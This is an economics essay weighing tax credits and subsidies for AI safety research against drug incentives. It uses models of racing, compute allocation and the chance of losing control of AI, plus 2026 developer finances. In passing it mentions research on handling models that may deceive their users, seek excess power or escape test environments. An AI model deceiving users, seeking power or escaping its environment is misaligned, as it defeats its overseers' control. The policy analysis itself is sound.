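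This is a company's account of its own success, and Kahn adds that Claude was winning business customers largely because it outperformed its rivals at tasks such as coding. Kate Jensen, who led Anthropic's operation in the Americas, attributed much of customers' trust to whether the model did what they asked. That kind of reliability overlaps with safety, but a model that follows a bank's instructions perfectly can still be dangerous when a thief uses it.

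Amodei also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic was under enormous commercial pressure and that its safety work made this harder to bear (Fortune, 2026). In August, Fortune (2026) suggested that his constant warnings about AI might be part of the company's problem, even though its emphasis on safety had reassured corporate buyers. These accounts are consistent if only some safety work helps attract customers.

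Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock market listing is also mixed evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company plays down its willingness to accept real costs for safety. But Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that Anthropic also told investors it had delayed releases and limited access to new models while its safety measures caught up. A delay costs sales, at least in the short run, so Anthropic seems to do some safety work that its customers don't pay for. A credit might fund more of this work, but it would also subsidize the safety work that customers already pay for, which may be nearly all the safety work that less careful developers do.

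### When a supplier profits from safety

In Tsoy's October 2026 model, a supplier sells a chatbot to competing travel agencies and recovers only part of the value of its safety work through its fees. Its share depends mainly on its bargaining power. The agencies can also add their own safety training.

The shortfall can be large. Suppose the supplier charges a flat subscription and keeps half of what its safety work is worth to the agencies, and the value of its safety data to them grows with the square root of the amount. As long as the agencies still add some training themselves, the supplier will collect only a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's total profit. So even safety work with obvious commercial value may be undersupplied, and a subsidy for it would not necessarily be entirely wasted.

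But the subsidy's effect depends heavily on who receives it. Suppose each agency wants protection equivalent to 100 units of safety data. If the supplier provides 50, each agency adds 50. If a subsidy leads the supplier to provide 60, each agency adds only 40, and travellers are no safer than before. The agencies have saved money at the taxpayer's expense. To raise the total, the government would have to subsidise the agencies, or pay the supplier enough to provide more than 100 units on its own.

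Tsoy also compares subsidies with fines for accidents. Fines lead to more safety work by making errors more expensive, but they lower profits and could discourage businesses from using AI. Subsidies can raise both safety and profits, but the government has to fund them. Tsoy suggests that it could recover some of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

Tsoy models everyday errors rather than catastrophes and assumes that extra safety training never makes an AI model less useful. Developers and their customers have the most reason to pay for safety themselves under these conditions. Tsoy's model is therefore good evidence that a credit for routine safety training would partly replace private spending, but not that a credit for research on catastrophes would do the same.

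### Safety research that also advances capabilities

Gan does consider catastrophes, and asks how a regulator should divide a developer's computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Capability research starts with 50 percent, safety research with 5 percent and customers with 45 percent. The regulator can move computing power into safety research, but it has to limit how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities are delayed. In the main scenario, Gan assumes a 75 percent chance that humans lose control of AI if nothing changes, but also tries much lower figures.

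In some versions of the model, a unit of safety computing does a fifth as much for capabilities as a unit of capability research. If the regulator raises the safety share from 5 to 14.5 percent at customers' expense, capability research then runs about 2 percent faster at any given date and level of capability. The extra speed does little harm in this model, where the chance of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 58.7 percent, compared with 58.1 percent if safety work does not affect capabilities.

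The regulator loses more by not knowing about the side benefit. Customers get better models sooner, which makes up for some of the service they gave up. A regulator that knew this could have moved more computing into safety without exceeding its limit, cutting the chance of catastrophe to about 53.2 percent.

Gan repeats the exercise for 13 versions of how safety research might work, and the regulator must choose one fixed division of computing before knowing which version is true. When safety work doesn't help capabilities, this ignorance raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points. When it does help, the increase can reach 5.9 points at the main budget. Learning whether safety research also advances capabilities would eliminate that largest increase, but learning whether it is unproductive would not reduce it.

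A developer should need less public money to do safety research that also improves its model. A government that doesn't know which research has this effect will probably overpay for some research and underpay for the rest. Gan's model can't show how much a subsidy would add, because in it the regulator dictates the shares and the developer has no profit motive.

### The cost of each additional dollar

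Suppose a developer spent $200 million on safety last year and spends $260 million this year, after Congress introduces a 25 percent credit. The developer had already planned to spend $240 million this year, so the credit caused only $20 million of the $60 million increase.

If the credit covers all safety spending, the government spends $65 million to induce $20 million of new research, or $3.25 per induced dollar. With the same money, it could have paid the full cost of projects that nobody had planned and gotten more than three times as much new research. If the credit covers only the increase over last year's spending, it costs $15 million, or $0.75 per induced dollar, compared with $1 if the government paid the full cost.

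The full credit would cost less than a dollar per induced dollar only if it induced more than $80 million of new work. The credit on the increase would have to induce more than about $13 million. Under Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan, a developer has to exceed last year's spending to qualify, but in Haykel's worked example the benefit then applies to everything the developer spends, which makes the plan a version of the more expensive full credit.

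A credit on the increase in spending may lead to much less new work than the example assumes if the baseline is always last year's spending. An extra $20 million this year earns a $5 million credit but also raises next year's baseline by $20 million, which cuts next year's credit by $5 million as long as the developer's spending keeps growing. The developer therefore gains little more than the use of $5 million for a year.

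Congress could fix the baseline at one year's spending, but the AI industry is growing too fast for that to work for long. According to Gan, Anthropic's quarterly spending on computing and infrastructure quadrupled in a year, reaching $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If the developer's safety budget grew at the same rate, it would go from $200 million to $800 million in a year. A 25 percent credit on the increase would cost $150 million and might not lead to any safety work that the developer wouldn't have done anyway.

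Rewarding a rise in the share of computing that goes to safety would make more sense, but developers would need better records. Anthropic has estimated that about 6 percent of its research computing goes to safety, but Gan notes that the figure is based on best-effort labels from a single week.

No record could show what a developer would have spent without the credit. Companies change their spending plans for many reasons, and a credit introduced soon after an event like the Hugging Face break-in would pay for spending increases that the break-in had caused. Economists can sometimes estimate a credit's effect by comparing companies that narrowly qualify with those that narrowly miss out, as Chen and colleagues did in China, but there may be too few frontier developers for that.

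The orphan drug credit has the same weakness. It applies to all qualifying trial costs, including those of drugs that would have reached the market anyway, and some orphan drugs also sell widely as treatments for common diseases. The patient limit at least makes it likely that sales for the rare disease alone will be small. There is no equally simple sign that an AI safety project would be unprofitable.

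### Whether outside money replaces company money

An argument put to AI safety donors in September 2026 goes further: outside money may add almost nothing. On this view, customers, investors and the fear of scandal lead a company to make its models safe up to a certain point. If a donor funds some of the research needed to reach that point, the company can use the results and spend less itself. A donor who funds $10 million of work on stopping agents from escaping their test environments might just save developers $10 million. Tsoy's travel agencies also cut back when the supplier does more.

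The Hugging Face break-in gave developers stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety and made governments pay more attention. If donors fund work that prevents the next visible incident, they may also prevent the reaction that would have led to more spending and better laws. On this argument, donors should leave routine work to the companies and fund work the companies would not do, such as highly ambitious alignment research, ways to verify international treaties, and political advocacy.

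This account is simplified and includes no data on how much companies cut back. Developers also differ, and a small company might adopt a free safety technique that it would never have paid to invent. The step about incidents is riskier still, because the next one might be too large to serve as a warning.

A tax credit also differs from a donor's research because the developer gets the money only if it spends its own. The credit makes each project cheaper, so the developer should do more projects than it otherwise would, but a 25 percent credit doesn't add many. Here are three invented projects that cost $10 million each, or $7.5 million after the credit.

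| Project | Value to the developer | Value to everyone else | Without the credit | With the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a coding agent from leaking passwords | $15 million | $10 million | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Test for a rare fault that worries a few customers | $8 million | $10 million | Does not | Goes ahead |
| Look for a new way to detect deception | $4 million | $100 million | Does not | Does not |

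The government pays $5 million and gets one new project, the test for a rare fault. It doesn't get the research on deception, which is worth far more to the public. The credit favours work that is already close to profitable, so much of what it adds will resemble what developers do anyway. A 60 percent credit would be just about enough to get the research on deception done, but would cost the government $18 million across the three projects. That would still be a good deal for the public in this example, though a $10 million grant for the research on deception alone would be better.

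A small tax credit can't make a drug with very low expected sales profitable either. The orphan drug law also grants seven years of exclusivity, which makes a successful drug worth more to the company. Nothing in the AI proposals would raise the value of a safety technique that customers don't want by as much.

### Exploratory research

Supporters of a subsidy can accept most of this and still have a good case, because a company that profits from routine safety work may neglect research with more distant or widely shared benefits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes this argument about frontier developers. Competition gives them good reason to reduce frequent errors such as made-up facts, since a developer that eliminated these would have a large advantage over its rivals. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such advantage because customers may never notice the difference.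 A start-up that needs to increase its revenue quickly also can't easily wait for the benefit.

The paper's evidence that developers neglect these risks is suggestive. It cites news reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or finished them only after releasing the model. It also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts said that safety research should get more priority or much more. When the question mentioned everyday problems such as biased decisions as examples of safety research, about the same share chose one of those two answers, but fewer chose "much more." This may mean that experts think catastrophic risks are more neglected than everyday ones. But the survey measured only opinion, and it was done before the Hugging Face break-in gave companies a new reason to worry.

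The case for subsidies is stronger for research that nobody yet knows how to turn into a product. Several important fields are very young. Work on using AI models safely even if they are trying to deceive their users had barely begun when the paper appeared, and detailed study of the circuits inside models was only about five years old. Some researchers think that developers will eventually need entirely different designs whose safety they can prove mathematically.

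Suppose a new method costs $10 million to discover and would be worth $4 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $20 million, but none of them would pay for it alone. Each could profit from routine safety work and still turn the project down. The spillover makes the research worth subsidising even before counting the benefit to the public.

Developers fund some exploratory research without a subsidy. Anthropic has invested in interpretability for years, and Kahn observes that businesses also want to know why a model gives the answers it does. This doesn't refute the argument, since a company can do some of this research and still do too little, but it means that additionality changes over time. A grant for interpretability in 2020 probably paid for work that no company would have done, whereas a similar grant today might pay for work a developer has already planned.

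This supports public grants, which the insurance paper calls essential, more than it supports a tax credit. A developer that can claim the same 25 percent on any safety project will tend to choose the projects that help it most, and those rarely have the largest spillovers.

Guest and colleagues recommend that governments look for research that reduces large risks a lot and improves products only a little. Their examples include detecting when a model behaves in an unfamiliar way, preventing models from seeking more power than a task needs, and deliberately building small models with dangerous faults to study them. Reviewers of their paper sometimes disagreed with the examples. A grant-maker can ask several experts about one proposal and change its mind the following year, but a tax authority would need a list that Congress had written into law.

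## Subsidising a few wealthy companies

How much new research a subsidy buys also depends on who receives it. A company with a promising project but no money may not pursue it without help, whereas a company with $100 billion available can already pay for any research it wants. Drug incentives reach both kinds of company, but an AI safety credit would go mainly to a few companies that investors are eager to fund.

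### The companies that collect drug incentives

Any company that tests a designated drug can claim the orphan drug credit, whether it is a multinational or a start-up with one drug candidate and no products on the market. Many start-ups develop drugs. In 2010 the US government offered $1 billion to companies with no more than 250 employees that were developing new treatments, and nearly 3,000 of them received a share. Large companies collect drug incentives too, and some schemes attract only them. GSK and Pfizer were the only suppliers in the first round of the pneumococcal scheme, since few other companies were close to having a suitable vaccine.

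Frontier AI has far fewer participants. Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, and one of them, Nvidia, mainly sells chips. Smaller companies could also claim a credit like the one from Americans for Responsible Innovation. But a credit pays in proportion to spending, so most of the money would probably go to the largest developers.

### Revenue, losses and cash

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to examine because the company filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026. It had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, about 14 times as much as a year earlier (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). An amendment a week later added the third quarter, in which Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The company attributed the loss mainly to computing power rented at short notice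 and to non-cash charges for a donation programme (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

Anthropic was not short of money despite the loss. By Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, it had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it. The November listing brought in more than $81.3 billion, the most any company has initially raised by going public, and valued Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026)). The shares closed their first day 17 percent above the offer price (Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026)).

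OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, but it "remains far off from profitability," according to the Wall Street Journal (quoted in Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of more than $10.9 billion for the quarter, up from $10.1 billion in the previous quarter. Investors nevertheless valued the company at $852 billion in mid-2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

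| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating result, same quarter | Profit of about $2.5 billion | Loss of about $10.9 billion |
| Valuation | About $1.5 trillion (November 2026) | $852 billion (mid-2026) |

Anthropic's adjusted figure leaves out pay in shares and the charitable charges. OpenAI may adjust its figure differently, so the two are only roughly comparable.

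Google and Meta can pay for AI from their advertising profits. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Google's parent company together expect to spend more than $800 billion on data centres, computing equipment and other capital in 2026, according to the Tax Policy Center's *The Tax Code Already Has An AI Policy*.

Much less is public about what developers spend on safety. Franzen reports that Anthropic's first-half costs included $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure and $3.15 billion for staff, and safety research falls partly under each. Anthropic estimates that about 6 percent of its research computing goes to safety, but that share can't simply be applied to the $8.95 billion, which presumably also covers running models for customers.

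If Anthropic had $1 billion of qualifying safety spending a year, a 25 percent credit would be worth $250 million. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's operating expenses for the quarter were $17.5 billion. That is about $190 million a day, so the credit for a whole year would cover about 32 hours of operating expenses.

### Why small companies respond more

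Some of the best evidence that research subsidies work comes from much smaller companies. In *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?*, Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2023) studied a British tax relief that was more generous to small and medium-sized companies. In 2008 the UK raised the asset limit for the better terms from €43 million to €86 million. They compared companies just under the new limit with those just over it, based on accounts from 2007. Companies had little chance to adjust those accounts to the new rules, so the two groups should have been much alike apart from the tax relief.

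Companies just under the limit later did roughly twice as much research as those just over it and filed about 60 percent more patents. The economists think the response was so large because many of these companies probably had trouble raising money. The British scheme also paid cash to smaller companies that had no taxable profit.

*Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) found something similar for US grants. The Department of Energy ranks small businesses that apply for research grants and funds those above a cut-off, so Howell compared companies that narrowly won with companies that narrowly lost. A first grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later attracting venture capital from about 10 percent to 19 percent. It also led to more patents and made the company more likely to earn revenue. The effects were stronger for companies that had more trouble raising money. Later grants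 of about $1 million had much smaller effects.

Howell's explanation is that the first grant pays for a prototype. Without one, investors can't easily tell a good idea from a bad one and may refuse to fund either. A small company may therefore be unable to start a profitable project without a subsidy, whereas a company with plenty of cash can already start every project that looks profitable.

Neither study included anything like a frontier developer. Even the larger companies in the British comparison had assets of just over €86 million, and Anthropic now takes in more than that in a day. But larger companies do respond to the cost of research. *Do R&D Tax Credits Work?* (Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen, 2002) compared nine rich countries over nearly two decades, using national totals to which large companies contribute heavily. It estimates that a 10 percent fall in the cost of research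 raises the amount of research by about 1 percent at first and by about 10 percent in the long run. If AI developers responded the same way, a 25 percent credit would eventually produce a worthwhile increase, but very little of it would come in the first year. This delay is a serious drawback in an industry where Anthropic's revenue can grow twelvefold in a year.

### A problem of allocation

Arbel's claim that the orphan drug credit redirected rich companies' spending is also an answer to the evidence about small companies. Arbel argues that the credit solved an allocation problem, by changing where companies spent their next dollar, and "did not solve a financing problem."

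A credit can work on wealthy companies in principle, because it makes safety research cheaper relative to other research, and a rich company can respond to a change in relative prices as well as a poor one. The history of orphan drugs is less clear, because many developers were not well resourced and the credit was only one of several incentives.

Arbel's main example from AI is OpenAI's broken promise of computing power to its safety team, Superalignment. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

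Kahn (2024) first reported, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that OpenAI had not kept this promise. About half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never gave it anything close to 20 percent. The team had about 25 members by the end and drew on a computing budget that OpenAI reset every quarter. The company's leaders routinely refused its requests for more chips between resets. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

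In Kahn's article, the figure of 1 to 2 percent is only an example of how loosely OpenAI had worded the pledge. One person pointed out that the company could give the team 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The claim that the team actually received about 1 to 2 percent comes from the New Yorker in April 2026. According to Tech Brew, a business newsletter, the magazine also reported that the team got the oldest hardware.

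The pledge was also for 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the company's total could shrink as that total grew. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it owed the team 20, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. If the company's total had since grown to 400 units, OpenAI could give the team 1.25 percent of it and still meet the pledge. On the loosest reading, OpenAI had until 2027 to deliver the full amount, but it dissolved the team in May 2024.

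Whatever the exact share was, the example supports Arbel's diagnosis, because OpenAI had the chips and chose to use them for other things. It is less clear that a tax credit would have changed that choice. OpenAI had already made a prominent promise to supply the chips, and the prospect of embarrassment was not enough to make it keep that promise.

### When computing power is scarce

A credit covers part of what a company spends on computing power. But if the company can't get as many chips as it wants, using one for safety costs it whatever that chip would have earned elsewhere, which can be much more than the company spends on it.

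Suppose an hour on a chip costs a developer $2 and would earn $6 if the product team used it. The developer will give the hour to the safety team only if it thinks the safety work is worth more than $6 to the company. A 25 percent credit pays 50 cents of the $2 bill, which lowers that threshold to $5.50. This is a reduction of about 8 percent, a third of the credit's rate. If the developer could buy as many hours as it liked at $2, the safety team would not be taking chips from anyone, and the credit would lower the threshold from $2 to $1.50, the full 25 percent.

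Frontier developers have recently been somewhere between these two cases. Anthropic told investors that it had sometimes wanted more computing power than cloud companies would supply, according to Franzen. By the third quarter of 2026 it could get more by paying extra, and it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing that it said cost significantly more than the same capacity under long contracts. The shortage may ease, since Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion over roughly the next two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. A safety credit would have more effect once that capacity arrives, but if demand for AI grows just as fast, product teams will still be able to outbid the safety team.

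The credit would also have to reach the people who decide on the safety team's requests. At OpenAI, the vice president of research told the team that its requests had failed, and other executives were involved in the decisions. A tax credit arrives later, on the company's tax return, and doesn't give the safety team any chips unless the company adds the saving to the team's budget. A company could do this, but executives who had just refused the team's requests might prefer to treat the credit as general income.

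A credit could avoid some of these problems by requiring developers to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety. A developer that fell short would lose the whole credit, so the last few chips needed to reach the minimum would be worth far more to it than 50 cents an hour. The law would then have to specify what OpenAI's pledge did not, including which chips count towards the total and over what period.

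### When researchers are scarce

Safety research also needs experienced people, and a subsidy can't produce them quickly. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used survey data on scientists' and engineers' earnings and found that when the US government spent more on research, part of the money went into higher pay for people who would have been doing research anyway. This happened because most research spending goes on salaries and the number of scientists changes slowly. The effect was particularly strong in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research such policies buy may be 30 to 50 percent too high.

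In the extreme case, a credit buys no additional research. Suppose there are 200 senior safety researchers, each earning $1 million a year, and no more can be trained in the near future. With a 25 percent credit, each one costs a developer $750,000. Developers compete to hire them until pay reaches about $1.33 million, which brings the cost after the credit back to $1 million. The government then pays about $67 million a year for the same 200 people to do the same work.

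The effect may be worse outside the companies. A university, a charity or a government testing institute pays no corporate tax, so it can't use the credit, but it still has to compete with the new salaries. Some of its researchers will leave for the developers, and their move will count as extra safety spending under the credit even though the total amount of research has not changed.

Safety researchers may be easier to find than physicists were in Goolsbee's data. Many engineers who work on capabilities have most of the skills that safety research requires, and some would switch for higher pay. Supporters of a credit would welcome that shift. Over several years, higher pay should also attract students. And if AI systems take over more of the research, as Anthropic seems to expect, progress may be limited less by the supply of researchers and more by computing power. Anthropic warned in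 its amended filing that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI," as Rijo reports.

### Credits for companies that pay no tax

A tax credit reduces a tax bill, so a company without taxable profit has no bill to reduce. Unless the credit is refundable, so that the government pays it out in cash, the company has to save it for a later year. US law generally lets a business carry unused credits forward for up to 20 years, without interest. If a company discounts future money at 10 percent a year, a $250 million credit that it can't use for five years is worth about $155 million today, and one that it can't use for ten years is worth about $96 million.

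OpenAI would probably be in this position. Its losses of more than $10 billion a quarter make taxable profit unlikely, and a company can set past losses against much of its later profit. Anthropic is closer to paying tax, but it made a small operating loss in both the first half and the third quarter of 2026. Losses for tax purposes can differ from accounting losses by billions of dollars. One reason is that a company can deduct the whole cost of computing equipment in the year it buys it, as the Tax Policy Center explains, so a developer that is building fast can report less profit to the tax authority than to its shareholders.

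A non-refundable credit would therefore be worth most to Google, whose parent company makes large taxable profits, and much less to OpenAI. The difference would not depend on which company does better safety research or needs more encouragement to do it.

The orphan drug credit has the same defect. A start-up testing its first drug has no sales and usually owes no tax, so the credit does little for it when it most needs money. The expected saving may help it attract investors or a buyer, but it still has to raise the full cost of the trial. This gives some support to Arbel's view that the credit was never mainly a way of financing poor companies. It also means the strong British results may not carry over to a US credit, because loss-making companies in the British scheme could get cash.

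The refundable or saleable credit Haykel suggests would solve the problem in principle. But Congress would then be sending cash to companies worth about a trillion dollars, including one that had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Legislators may find that harder to defend than giving cash to a start-up with one drug.

### What changes with only a few recipients

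A prize works best when many teams try to win it, because each may try a different method and none can count on the money. With five possible winners, one may be so far ahead that the others don't try. The funder then pays the leader for something it might have done anyway. A small group of companies can also bargain with the funder. The pneumococcal scheme began with two suppliers, and the donors still can't be sure how much less they could have offered without losing one.

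Companies also have more reason to lobby when only a few receive the subsidy. If a looser definition of safety research is worth $100 million a year, split equally among 1,000 companies, each gains $100,000, which would hardly pay for a lobbyist. If five companies share it, each gains $20 million. Frontier developers know more about the technology than the officials who would write the definition. Anthropic has already circulated its own draft of a federal AI law.

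On the other hand, a government can supervise five companies much more closely than 1,000. Officials could audit every claim and negotiate with each developer separately. A contract could specify how many chips a safety team gets each month and let an inspector check the computer logs, which would have exposed a shortfall like the one at OpenAI within weeks. Some developers may agree to this kind of access. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but will adopt stricter measures only if the whole industry does. An industry-wide agreement is at least conceivable with so few companies. Drug regulators could never have negotiated one with thousands of firms, which is partly why drug incentives rely on general rules that any company can use.

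## Paying the companies that create the risk

A company developing a drug for a rare disease doesn't cause the disease, whereas a frontier AI developer that trains more powerful models creates some of the danger that safety research addresses.

Many people would find it unfair to pay a company to reduce a danger it creates. The payment could also be inefficient. A subsidy for rare-disease drugs succeeds when it attracts more companies, but an AI safety subsidy that makes frontier development more profitable may lead to more of the activity that causes the harm.

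### A tax on harm and a subsidy for reducing it

The economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates set out the problem in *The Theory of Environmental Policy*, a standard text on pollution. A factory gains $10 by emitting one ton less smoke, whether it is taxed $10 for every ton it emits or paid $10 for every ton it cuts. Either way, it will install any filter that costs less than $10 per ton of smoke removed.

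But the tax lowers a factory's profits and the subsidy raises them, so over time the tax drives some factories out of business, while the subsidy keeps weak ones open and attracts new ones. If ten factories emit 10 tons each, and a subsidy cuts this to 8 tons each but brings in three more factories, total emissions rise from 100 tons to 104. Baumol and Oates showed that a subsidy can reduce every firm's pollution and still increase the industry's total.

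The same thing can happen with an AI model. In this invented example (all figures in millions of dollars), releasing a model would earn its developer 100 and do 130 of harm to outsiders, such as fraud victims. Safeguards costing 20 would reduce the harm to 90. The government could tax the developer for the full harm, or pay it 40 for the harm the safeguards prevent. The developer's most profitable choice under each policy is in bold.

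| Choice | Harm to outsiders | Net result for society | Profit, no policy | Profit, tax | Profit, subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 130 | −30 | **100** | −30 | 100 |
| Release with safeguards | 90 | −10 | 80 | −10 | **120** |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 |

Under either policy, adding safeguards costs the developer 20 and brings it 40 in lower tax or subsidy payments. The tax also makes the developer pay for the remaining 90 of harm, so it doesn't release the model. Under the subsidy, the developer adds the safeguards but still releases the model, and society loses 10.

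The subsidy could also bring in a second developer with a weaker product. If releasing that product would do the same harm but lose the developer 10, the developer would stay out of the market without a policy. With the subsidy, it could spend 20 on safeguards, collect 40 and make a profit of 10, while outsiders suffered another 90 of harm.

In principle, the government could fix the subsidy by also paying developers for the harm they avoid by not releasing a model. The first developer would get 130 for cancelling its model's release, more than the 120 it could earn by releasing it. But then any company could ask for 130 by announcing a dangerous model it never meant to build, and the government would have to guess which plans were real.

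The argument depends on the release harming society on balance even with safeguards. If safeguards cut the harm to 60 rather than 90, the release would benefit society by 20, and both a tax and a subsidy equal to the harm avoided would lead to a release with safeguards. The table also leaves out any value customers get beyond the price they pay, which could turn a loss of 10 into a benefit. People who think frontier development is worth its risks once developers take reasonable precautions therefore have much less reason to worry about making it more profitable, though they might still worry about its speed.

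The proposed credits are also far smaller than the subsidy in the table. A 25 percent credit on safeguards that cost 20 pays 5. The developer would still be 15 worse off with safeguards and would leave them out unless its customers valued them. The credit would also be unlikely to keep a frontier developer in business, since a year's worth might cover little more than a day of Anthropic's operating expenses. At this rate, the credit would probably have little effect on the amount of frontier development. The effect would be more serious if the government raised the credit enough to pay for safeguards that developers would otherwise omit.

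### Safety work in a race

Developers choose how fast to build their models as well as whether to release them. Gan models the choice of speed in a November 2026 paper on racing. In the paper, three developers start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and compete to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. As in Gan's model of safety research, each puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. At this pace they finish in 18 months.

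Slowing down would give safety research more time. But a developer that slows down may lose the market to a rival, and it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. Gan calculates how much one more month of delay has to reduce the danger before a developer will accept it:

minimum reduction = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly rate at which a delayed payoff loses value, κ is the strength of the advantage from a head start, and π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner. With three developers, *r* at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the two terms are 0.75 and 7.5 percent. A developer will therefore accept a month's delay only if it lowers the danger by about 8.3 percent, measured in cumulative hazard, which is close to a probability when it is small. If the three decided together, a reduction of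 0.25 percent would be enough, because none of them could gain on the others.

More safety research changes nothing in this formula, and neither would the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed. Gan compares what happens when a rule binds every developer:

| Rule for all three developers | Safety share of computing | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 75.0% |
| More safety research | 25% | 53.6% |
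| Speed limit that delays the finish by at most a year | 5% | 47% |
| Speed limit that is best for the developers jointly | 5% | 5.8% |
| The same kind of speed limit with more safety research | 25% | 4.1% |

Quintupling safety research reduces the risk a lot, but the developers give up some of that reduction to go faster. They raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing, which leaves none for customers. They can do this because Gan's model counts only the final outcome of the race, not the revenue earned during it. Real companies need that revenue, so they would probably speed up less, and the safety research might then reduce the risk more than the table indicates.

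The best joint speed limit is close to a halt. It cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of computing and stretches the race from 18 months to 69. A limit that delays the finish by at most a year does only about seven points better than the higher safety share. In the model, then, the case for choosing a speed limit over a safety subsidy is strong for a drastic limit but much weaker for a moderate limit. The model also treats the safety share as a requirement, and a subsidy would have to be very generous to persuade developers to spend five times as much on safety.

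These inputs are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project that relies on judgement. With a starting risk of 25 percent, the best joint speed limit reduces the risk to 3.8 percent, so slowing down would achieve much less.

Gan also tests what happens if safety research becomes a quarter more productive, the kind of improvement public research grants might achieve. If the developers kept their original speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent, so about three-quarters of the benefit remains.

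### Subsidies that make computing cheaper

A credit would affect the race more directly if it made all of a developer's computing cheaper. A credit restricted to safety computing could do this only if the restriction failed. For example, a developer that could claim for a large part of a shared cluster, including chips it used for other work, would in effect get a discount on everything it ran there.

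Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study how such a discount affects safety. In their model, competing developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, while a disaster costs all of them. They produce performance and safety as follows:

performance = *B* × (performance computing)^β

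safety = *A* × (safety computing)^α × performance^(−θ)

*A* and *B* measure how productive a developer is at each task, and α and β measure how quickly results improve with more computing. The key quantity, θ, measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more powerful. Safety is expressed as the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 9 means nine-to-one odds, or a 90 percent chance.

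For example, suppose α and β are both one half and a discount leads a developer to buy four times as much computing for both performance and safety. Its performance doubles. The additional safety computing doubles its odds of avoiding a disaster, but the better performance divides those odds by 2^θ. If θ is 1, these effects cancel out. If θ is 1.5, the odds fall from 9 to about 6.4, and the chance of avoiding a disaster falls from 90 to 86 percent. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise to about 12.7, and the chance rises to 93 percent.

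Jensen and colleagues find that when the developers are identical, cheaper computing improves safety only if α is greater than θβ, meaning that added computing must improve safety faster than higher performance undermines it. Nobody knows whether this holds for frontier AI.

Discounting computing for one developer can increase or reduce safety, depending on the size of the discount. If the discount is large enough, other developers can't realistically compete, and the favored developer can spend its cheap computing on safety. The chance of a safe outcome then approaches 100 percent as that developer's price approaches zero. This assumes that developers want only to win, and not to build powerful AI sooner for its own sake. A modest discount can reduce safety because the race continues and a developer that falls behind may neglect safety to catch up. In one set of calculations with a half-price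 discount, the safest policy when θ was high was to give nobody the discount.

Subsidizing the most careful developer may lead its rivals to take more risks, which the careful developer may not be able to offset. A modest subsidy is reliably better spent on the careful developer only if its rival thinks safety is very easy to achieve and the danger comes solely from whoever wins the race.

Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer at many combinations of values but did not prove them in general. They also kept the number of developers fixed, so their model leaves out the harm a subsidy could do by attracting new developers, which is the problem Baumol and Oates identified.

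Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, suggests that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better than a general price cut. The discount would give developers a reason to improve safety if the audit measured something that mattered.

### The refined coal credit

A US tax credit for refined coal paid companies to make a harmful product less harmful. Refined coal is coal treated with chemicals before a power station burns it. Companies could claim about $7 a ton if the treatment cut emissions of nitrogen oxides by 20 percent and of either sulphur dioxide or mercury by 40 percent. All three pollutants harm human health.

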